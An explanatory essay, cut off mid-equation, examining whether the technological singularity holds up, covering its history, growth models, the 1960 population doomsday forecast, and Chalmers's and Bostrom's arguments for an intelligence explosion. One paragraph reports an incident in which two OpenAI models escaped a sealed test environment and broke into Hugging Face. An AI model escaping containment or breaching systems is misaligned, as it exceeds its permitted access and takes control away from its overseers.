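# Does the technological singularity hold up as a prediction that AI will surpass human understanding?

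## What people mean by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point when change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes too fast or too strange for humans to foresee or follow. In the usual story, engineers build a machine that designs machines better than they can, that machine designs a better one, and before long the most capable minds on Earth are machines. Mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, nearly always as a future event.

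Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has described the singularity as both present and still to come. On 25 July 2026 he told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", a remark which Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney discuss in *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026). In an episode of The a16z Show released on 6 December, he agreed with "the SF crowd", the technology world of San Francisco, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity", according to *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). Around the time of the July remark, he also said on another podcast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, was very close, according to 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.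 That is odd alongside the July remark, because most accounts have AGI arriving before the singularity.

Altman's July and December remarks are consistent if he meant a period in the first and an event in the second, since "singularity" can mean either. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes "an event or phase" that will radically change human civilisation, and perhaps human nature. There is also no agreed, measurable threshold for the singularity, as *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) pointed out.

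Riemer and Peter disagree. Writing in Mapping Ignorance, they think the term has a precise meaning: a system repeatedly improves itself, and machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. They deny that OpenAI's systems do either. A language model's parameters, its billions of internal settings, stay fixed once training ends, so the model learns nothing from what it does afterwards. As an example, they cite an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which two of its models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They note that the models were identical before and after the incident.

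A definition of the singularity that includes recursive self-improvement still leaves room to argue about what counts. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI does the next round better. A model with fixed parameters cannot complete this loop alone, but it can contribute to one run by a company, by writing code and proposing experiments for training its successor. The loop can also include hardware. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, distinguishes improvements in software, chip technology and chip production, each of which AI might come to drive.

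### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and modern computing and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live, which seemed to be bringing humanity closer to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam summarized the conversation without quoting it, so it is unclear which of them chose the word. The passage directly follows von Neumann's worry that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science, and it does not mention thinking machines.

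Both men would have known the technical term "essential singularity", which means a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it has no limit there, not even infinity. If they had that meaning in mind, they were picturing old rules breaking down, not a number growing without end.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever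 need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He expected the first one to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and hoped that a theory of the brain would partly explain its behaviour. He asked of the later machines, which other machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" His paper already contains both a claim about growth and a claim about what humans can work out, which later writers often treated as one. The modern word for roughly what he had in mind is superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field.

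Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, did most to spread the name. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored, expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and saw four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
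- Large computer networks, together with their users, could wake up as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers could grow so close that the users themselves would count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only one of these is AI in the ordinary sense, and Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence with computers was probably the easier route. Riemer and Peter credit him with a narrower definition than he gave, in which a machine surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself.

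Vinge expected a break with the past because he thought new minds would solve problems much faster than humans do. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world itself. Humans can run through a "what if" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that minds able to run such trials even faster would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals, and that at that point "our models must be discarded". Science-fiction writers had met this problem first when they tried to work out in detail what technology might do. They found "an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer. This is the event-horizon claim, that humans cannot predict what follows the creation of minds smarter than their own. It is named after the boundary around a black hole, from inside which no light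 reaches an outside observer.

Vinge knew the von Neumann story but thought it left out the essential element, superhuman minds, since von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge believed that without such minds, the world would merely get a glut of riches that it never properly absorbed.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* popularized the idea, starts his argument from ordinary progress. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns". According to this law, each stage of biological or technological evolution supplies the methods for the next, so progress grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of growth also increases. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors,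 eventually reaches its limits, and another replaces it.

Kurzweil's process ends in a merger of human biology with technology, so the superintelligent beings are our descendants. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) treats this merger and the rise of separate machine minds as two distinct scenarios that share a name. Writers on machine minds often describe one of the greatest threats to human existence, while writers on the merger usually promise an end to disease, ageing and hunger. A newspaper article that mentions "the singularity" may be referring to either scenario.

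### Three claims under one name

By 2009 Sandberg had listed nine meanings of the term. In one, the singularity is the moment when technological growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect. In another, progress becomes infinite within a finite time, as in hyperbolic growth. Few people, if any, find that plausible, but Sandberg noticed that critics who took the word in its mathematical sense dismissed the whole subject as unphysical.

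Most discussion of the singularity falls into three groups, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described in his essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007). He linked accelerating change to Kurzweil, the event horizon to Vinge, and the intelligence explosion to Good and himself, and gave each school a core claim and a bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
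|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so forecasters can say fairly precisely when AI will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one can know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
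| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter, which closes a loop. | Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

Although the core claims support one another, Yudkowsky showed that the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. The forecaster is trying to predict what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible if the event-horizon claim is true. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after machines take over the research, but on the intelligence-explosion view it would be much faster.

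The three can also come apart completely, so that any one of them holds while the other two fail.

Accelerating change can occur without superhuman intelligence or an unpredictable future. During the decades of Moore's law, engineers used each generation of computers to help design the next, and capacity grew exponentially. No superhuman mind emerged, and the trend was predictable enough for companies to plan products years ahead. If AI research had stalled permanently in, say, 2000, hardware capacity could still have kept growing exponentially for years.

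An event horizon can arise without accelerating progress. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover" in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. If the machines start below humans and b is positive, they reach the human level at t = (X − a)/b and then surpass it. No machine has to improve itself, because human engineers could be adding the same amount every year. The crossing would still come as a shock, because people are much less sensitive to differences far below the human level than to differences near it. The machines would seem to stand still for a long time and then leap. If Vinge is right about smarter minds, nobody could foresee what happened after the crossing.

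An intelligence explosion could happen on its own if, after fifty years of stagnant technology, one laboratory stumbled on a program that improved itself and within months far surpassed humans. The explosion would itself be an acceleration, but the long-run claim would fail because nobody could have predicted the date from a smooth curve. The event-horizon claim could fail too. Yudkowsky illustrates that claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To predict Deep Blue's moves, you would have to play at its level. But an amateur playing against it could have predicted the result without being able to guess a single move. People who knew for certain what a superhuman AI was trying to achieve might likewise be able to predict the outcome but not how the AI would reach it.

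Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not evidence for all of them. A chart of falling computing costs supports accelerating change, but it does not show that an AI can speed up its own improvement, or that people could not predict the outcome if it did.

### What a testable version has to specify

The word "singularity" is too vague to test on its own. Following Eden and colleagues, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that any singularity hypothesis must contain a specified quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

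Writers define the singularity in terms of very different quantities. Good used intelligence, Kurzweil tracked computations per second per dollar, and others have used economic output. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson uses energy rate density, the rate of energy flow per unit of mass, which he can calculate for a galaxy as well as for an aeroplane. Intelligence is the hardest of these to measure. Eden concedes that IQ scores would lose their meaning for minds far above the human level, and no other scale is generally accepted.

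"Accelerate" is also ambiguous. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 over two equal periods has doubled both times, so its relative growth rate is constant, although the second step is twice as large. Thorstad points out that exponential growth accelerates only if one measures the size of the steps. Hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, accelerates on either measure and is a far stronger prediction.

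Advocates usually have in mind an enormous discontinuity, much more than a machine that matches a good engineer. The philosopher David Chalmers, one of the idea's main defenders, discusses a machine that is at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In 2016 Eden explicitly added superintelligence, which the earlier definition had only implied, to acceleration and discontinuity. A person can therefore believe that machines will overtake humans and still deny that there will be a singularity. Chaisson holds this unusual position. He accepts acceleration and expects superintelligence to emerge, but he rejects discontinuity, arguing that on a cosmic scale the step need be no more important than earlier rises in complexity.

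Altman's two remarks seem vague compared with this list. He didn't say what to measure or how large a break to look for, so nobody can check whether he was right in July or in December.

### Two ways to surpass human understanding

None of the definitions so far mentions understanding, yet much of the idea's appeal comes from the fear or hope that AI will surpass human understanding. That can mean that AI will understand more than humans do, or that humans will be unable to understand AI or what it finds and does.

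Altman touched on both in the December interview. He predicted that the coming generation of models, given a great deal of computing power, would invent things that had been impossible to invent before, from new chips to perhaps space elevators. This forecast of what AI can do bears on how much AI understands, although inventing something may not be the same as understanding it. He also worried about the human side, and wanted a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence so that people, in words that Sanders quotes, "can still understand and make good predictions about the future". He added that it may also be harder for people to control what they cannot understand.

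Neither meaning implies the other. A good physics teacher understands far more than the students do but can still help them follow every step of an explanation. A large company's old software can become so tangled that nobody on the staff can explain its behavior, even though the software understands nothing.

Vinge's distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity helps show what might put AI beyond human understanding. A weakly superhuman mind would be like a human one but much faster. Vinge imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the guards. One day for the guards would be more than 2,700 years for the prisoner, so they could never keep up. Yet a human could have each of the prisoner's thoughts, and with notes and enough time, the guards' descendants might work through them. A strongly superhuman mind would differ in kind. To illustrate this, Vinge asked whether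 a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of doggy living. If AI were as far beyond humans as humans are beyond dogs, more time and explanation would not close the gap. The dog is an analogy, however, and doesn't show whether such a gap above the human level is possible.

Human understanding may also improve. In Kurzweil's merger, people take on the new abilities themselves, and Altman told his hosts that the limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter". Anyone who predicts that AI will surpass human understanding therefore has to say whether they mean people with the brains they have now or people with whatever help machines and medicine can give them.

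## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops giving usable values. A simple example is 1/x, which grows past any number as x shrinks towards zero and has no value at zero. Popular accounts of the technological singularity often use this idea. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which discusses Kurzweil's forecasts, describes the rate of progress as the function that breaks down. But some kinds of growth never reach such a point, however fast they look.

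### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Let N be the size of something that grows, such as a population, t the time in years and k a constant. Under linear growth, N gains the same amount every year, so dN/dt = k. Under exponential growth, N gains the same percentage every year, so dN/dt = kN. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises in proportion to N, so dN/dt = kN².

Dividing the hyperbolic equation by N² shows why it leads to infinity. The left side becomes the rate at which 1/N falls, so 1/N drops by k every year, along a straight line. A line that keeps falling must reach zero. If it does so at date T, then 1/N = k(T − t), or

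N = 1/(k(T − t))

and N grows without limit as t approaches T. N doubles whenever the time left halves, so each doubling takes half of whatever time remains. With 20 years to go, the first doubling takes 10 years, the next 5 and the one after that 2.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 20 years.

Here are three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
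|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no value |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | −2 |

The exponential and hyperbolic quantities are equal in years 0 and 10, so someone who measured only in those years could not tell them apart. By year 1,000 the exponential quantity is about 10³⁰, which is still finite. The hyperbolic formula has no value in year 20 and gives negative numbers afterwards, which are impossible for a population.

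N can reach infinity on a definite date even if its growth rate rises more slowly than N². If dN/dt = kN^(1+ε), this happens for any ε above zero, though a small ε can put the date very far off. If ε is zero, growth is exponential and there is no such date. A modest difference in how strongly the growth rate depends on N can therefore determine whether there is a date to forecast.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

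The best-known forecast of this kind was about the human population. In *Doomsday*, an article in the journal Science, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves.

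Models of animal populations usually have growth slow as numbers rise, because the animals compete for food. These models fit fruit flies in milk bottles well. Von Foerster and his two co-authors thought humans were different because they communicate and cooperate, so a large population acts almost like a single player in a game against nature. In their view, more people means better living conditions and faster growth per head. Total growth then depends on N², with one factor of N because a larger population has more parents and the other because it has more people to come up with ideas.

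The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the curve that fitted them best. With τ for the number of years left, they got

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

Von Foerster and his colleagues left the exponent free, and the fitted value was within 1% of 1, the value for a simple hyperbola. The typical error was about 7%. The fitted date was 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. The .87 corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke.

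The date seemed to change little with the data used. According to the authors, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his time to get within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. The formula does worse when run backwards, placing the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. The authors included this result for fun, but it shows the risk of using the curve outside the period it was fitted to.

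The next table compares the formula's values for the start of each year with the mid-year figures in Infoplease's *Total Population of the World by Decade, 1950-2050*. All values are in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For three decades the formula's estimates were, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around 1993, about halfway to the predicted doomsday. By 2020 its estimate was more than three times the actual figure.

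### Why the formula failed

The acceleration had ended long before the 1990s. World population growth peaked at 2.2% a year in 1962 and 1963, according to Our World in Data, and the rate has since halved. The formula gives a growth rate of only about 1.5% a year in the early 1960s, rising to 2.7% by 1990 and 14% by 2020. Real population was growing faster than the formula predicted when the paper came out, and it stayed above the formula's totals for about thirty years. A forecaster who checked only the totals in 1985 would have thought the theory was accurate, although the mechanism behind it had already stopped working.

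That mechanism was a loop in which more people had more ideas, which produced more food and better medicine, which allowed more people to live. The last step failed when families in richer, healthier societies chose to have fewer children than they could support. The mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*, points out that women had five children on average in 1960 and have about 2.2 now. She also reports that the population took 121 years to grow from 1 billion to 2 billion, another 48 to reach 4 billion in 1974, and 48 more to reach 8 billion. Exponential growth would give two equal doubling times in a row. On von Foerster's curve, the last doubling would have taken about 26 years.

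Even if families had stayed large, the population could not have kept following the curve. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that it would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025, which is less time than a pregnancy takes.

The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted the curve again with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found hyperbolic growth only between about 1700 and 2000. On a graph of 1/N, those three centuries lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030, but after 2000 the points bend away from it. To follow the bend he replaced T − t, the time left, with an expression that is roughly

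√((T − t)² + w²)

where w is a fixed number of years. Far from T, the w hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. At T the expression equals w instead of zero, so the population has a peak there instead of an infinity. His best fit has w = 32 years and a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. He suggests that hyperbolic growth breaks down once the time it takes society to change shrinks to about the length of a human life.

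The data show the bend, but the peak is much less certain. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts world population at around 8.3 billion already, although Yakovenko used a World Bank series that runs slightly lower than the UN's. The UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, according to the think tank IISD. Yakovenko's curve is nearly symmetrical around 2030, so it falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. That would be a net loss of about 75 million people a year, more than the number who now die annually. He concedes that the peak could come a decade or two later.

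Other ways of removing the infinity give quite different futures. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had smoothed the hyperbola into a permanent plateau. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly increase would then peak at the singular date, whereas the real increase had already peaked by 2000. The hyperbola alone gave no basis for choosing between a plateau and a decline.

Von Foerster expected some kind of limit to take effect. Time magazine reported in 1960 that he did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to make a point. The paper proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat that would hold the population steady, and says this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. By Hart's figures, the birth rate has since halved without any central mechanism, from 32 births a year per thousand people to 16.

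People who have studied von Foerster differ somewhat on his point. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads the paper as a case for deliberate self-regulation, though he finds it unclear whether that meant birth control or coercion. Rocha (2026), who discussed the work with von Foerster, agrees in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster wanted humanity to act. But Rocha thinks the larger lesson was that past data cannot predict complex systems, because such systems adapt.

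### What a date means in a forecast about AI

When a growth model reaches infinity on a particular date, it is a sign that the model stops applying, usually some time before then. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an AI takeoff has a hyperbolic case that reaches infinity in this way, and so do some growth models of AI research, but no real machine will become infinitely intelligent on the date they give.

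That alone is little comfort to anyone who fears rapid change. The human population grew about tenfold between 1700 and 2000, and transformed the planet, before it stopped following the hyperbola. AI could follow a similar curve for long enough to change the world and then level off, and we could not tell from the equation how high it would get.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns gives exponential growth at a rate that itself rises, but even a double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), is finite at every date, so he has to choose a threshold to date the Singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he says that by 2045 "we will multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, and he calls this the Singularity.

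A billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings. If, for illustration, they are spread evenly between 2005, when Kurzweil's book came out, and 2045, each doubling takes 16 months. Setting the threshold for the singularity at a thousandfold increase would then date it to 2018, and setting it at a millionfold would date it to 2031 or 2032. Nothing special happens to the curve in any of these years. Kurzweil could still be right that a billionfold increase would transform human life, but he would need a separate argument about what minds can do at that level, because the curve doesn't show this.

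There is also a serious argument that AI could restore hyperbolic growth. The blogger Scott Alexander set it out in 2019, crediting most of the ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander argued that for most of history the world economy took less and less time to double, on a trend that would have reached infinity early in the twenty-first century. The doubling times stopped shrinking around 1960, which he attributed to population. Wealth had fed more people, who invented more things, which created more wealth. Once extra wealth no longer led to extra people, growth settled at a steady rate. Industrial machines could not make up for the missing people, because a tractor can replace farm workers but can't invent anything.

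AI that does research could fill this gap. A society could spend its wealth on AI researchers, whose discoveries would make it richer and let it buy still more of them. They would not have to be much smarter than humans, as long as money could keep increasing their numbers. In the equation, this would push ε above zero again. Whether ε would stay above zero depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If each discovery takes enough more effort than the last, growth could remain exponential or slower even with AI doing all the research.

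Alexander labelled his argument very speculative, and economic figures for the distant past are rough. He was also drawn to the idea that a single smooth curve fits all of history up to 1960, including the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko's population data don't fit such a curve well. He finds a break around 1700, when growth sped up roughly fourfold, and attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If Yakovenko is right, the long trend is a poor basis for predicting dates. But the break is a precedent for a new technology moving growth onto a faster curve, which Alexander thinks AI might do.

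Alexander accepted that a restored loop would eventually hit another bottleneck. By then, the loop could be moving much faster than human population growth ever did. A child takes twenty years or more to become a researcher, while a company can copy a trained AI model in minutes if it has the chips and electricity to run it. The shortest possible doubling time would then depend largely on how quickly people or machines can build chip factories and power stations.

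## The argument that AI will improve itself explosively

Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, but that alone does not produce an intelligence explosion. Each machine could design a better successor, as Good's reasoning implies, but if the improvements shrank each time, the machines might never become much better than the first one. An explosion also depends on how large the later improvements are and how long each one takes.

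### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

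1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers qualifies each premise, and the conclusion that AI++ will exist before too long, with the phrase "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is cautious by the standards of the subject.

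He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, ought to produce similar intelligence much faster. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, a forecast that now looks too cautious.

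The second premise relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain simulation isn't, because improving a simulation only makes it match the brain more closely.

For the third premise, Chalmers uses Good's loop. The first AI+ creates a system more intelligent than itself, which does the same, and each gain is no smaller than a fixed minimum. If that minimum is 10%, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

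Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational. Governments might ban the work, or an AI+ might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. He also counted resource shortages as defeaters. His argument concerns what machines could do in favourable conditions, so it can be sound even if no explosion ever happens. Anyone who wants a forecast from it has to estimate separately how likely the defeaters are.

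### The proportionality thesis

The loop keeps going only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. For example, a machine that is 10% more intelligent than its designer must be able to design one that is at least 10% more intelligent than itself.

The table gives the level of intelligence after a number of generations, starting from 1, for three patterns of gains.

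| Generations | 10% every time | 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% ... | 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% ... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.33 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.21 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 1.21 | 1.67 |

Constant gains compound without limit. When each gain is half the one before, which is Chalmers's own example of how the thesis could fail, intelligence levels off about 21% above the start. In the last column, the gains are 10% divided by the number of the generation. These gains also shrink towards zero, but intelligence has no ceiling. It doubles after about 620 generations and keeps rising, though few people would call that an explosion. Returns diminish in both of these cases, so knowing that they diminish isn't enough to tell whether intelligence will level off.

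The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever-smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his argument assumes a minimum gain for each generation, which rules out such a series. This answers the logical objection, but a sceptic can still doubt that a successor with the minimum gain will always be possible.

Constant gains can also be slow. At 10% per generation, a thousandfold increase takes 73 generations, or 146 years if each lasts two years. Chalmers therefore also considers a "speed explosion". Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many would fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics would end the series before that.

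He offers little evidence for the thesis. If anything, he says, a 10% increase in intelligence would bring breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by much more than 10%. He compares Turing with an average human. A relatively small difference in design ability led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

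Thorstad replies that Chalmers's Turing example is a single observation from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful. The thesis has to hold through many generations. He adds that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. It is also doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything, so they are a poor example of a designer producing a better designer.

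A short run of gains in today's systems is also weak evidence of explosive self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, warns that progress over a few generations does not imply sustained acceleration, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next arrive sooner.

A teacher in an audience at Berkeley gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Since training teachers is itself a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers suspects that the proportionality thesis fails here, because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains have limits. AI designers may escape this problem because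 they can redesign the system itself, but whether they do depends on facts about AI design that Good's argument doesn't establish. Chalmers wrote that the success of his case may depend largely on the thesis, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

### How strong a claim needs defending

Thorstad's general complaint is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calculates that even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, and most advocates expect faster growth than that. They also need the growth to last, and many things grow quickly for a while and then slow down. He thinks defenders of an explosion need to give many excellent reasons to expect one, and that the idea deserves little credence until they do, though he does not call it physically impossible.

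Some versions of the claim are more extraordinary than others. Harris, in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, takes it to mean that AI will become many times more intelligent than any human within years or months at most, whereas Chalmers allowed decades. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) define the singularity hypothesis as the prediction of a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research, and similarly distinguish a weak version from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence on progress in machine learning.

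A weaker claim could be almost as worrying. If AI compressed ten years of its own progress into one and then returned to the old pace, growth would not keep accelerating or approach infinity, but governments would have one year to prepare for changes they had expected over ten. Evidence for such a burst would barely change the case for sustained acceleration over many orders of magnitude, which is Thorstad's main target.

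### Bostrom's formula

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaced the proportionality thesis with a formula:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. Intelligence grows fast when optimisation power is high and recalcitrance is low.

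In Bostrom's example, which Thorstad discusses, a system doubles in capacity every 18 months while people put in constant effort. Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 when it begins to contribute to its own design. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if each unit of intelligence becomes easier to add as the system improves, so recalcitrance, the difficulty of adding a unit, must be proportional to 1/I. Once the system also contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, growth becomes hyperbolic. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

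These figures fit a simple equation in which the system's effort at the start equals the humans':

dI/dt = cI(1 + I)

Here c is the growth rate that gives an 18-month doubling. The (1 + I) is the combined effort of the humans and the system, and the other I comes from falling recalcitrance. The three cases below start at the same speed and differ only in their assumption about recalcitrance, but they give very different results.

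| Increase in intelligence | Recalcitrance falls as 1/I | Recalcitrance is constant | Recalcitrance rises with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 months | 10.5 months | 15 months |
| 10 times | 15.5 months | 3.7 years | 16 years |
| 100 times | 17.7 months | 8.5 years | 206 years |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 months | 13.5 years | about 2,150 years |

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. For example, engineers could run the system on more hardware or train it on a much larger library. Thorstad finds it plausible that these methods could improve an AI, but sees no reason to think they would keep working long enough to produce superintelligence. Bostrom relied on Moore's law and advances in software to argue that recalcitrance would keep falling.

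### Harder ideas and more researchers

The chip industry kept up with Moore's law only by putting in far more labour and capital. Thorstad cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity has fallen in other fields too. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

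Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and the ones that remain are harder. He expects AI researchers to face this difficulty just as human ones do, so replacing humans with AI would not help for long.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, argued in 2023 that hyperbolic growth can happen even when ideas get much harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how, starting from a standard economic model of research:

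dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology (here, the efficiency of AI software), L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work. β is above zero, and is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

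Now let AI do the research. More efficient software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, so L = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

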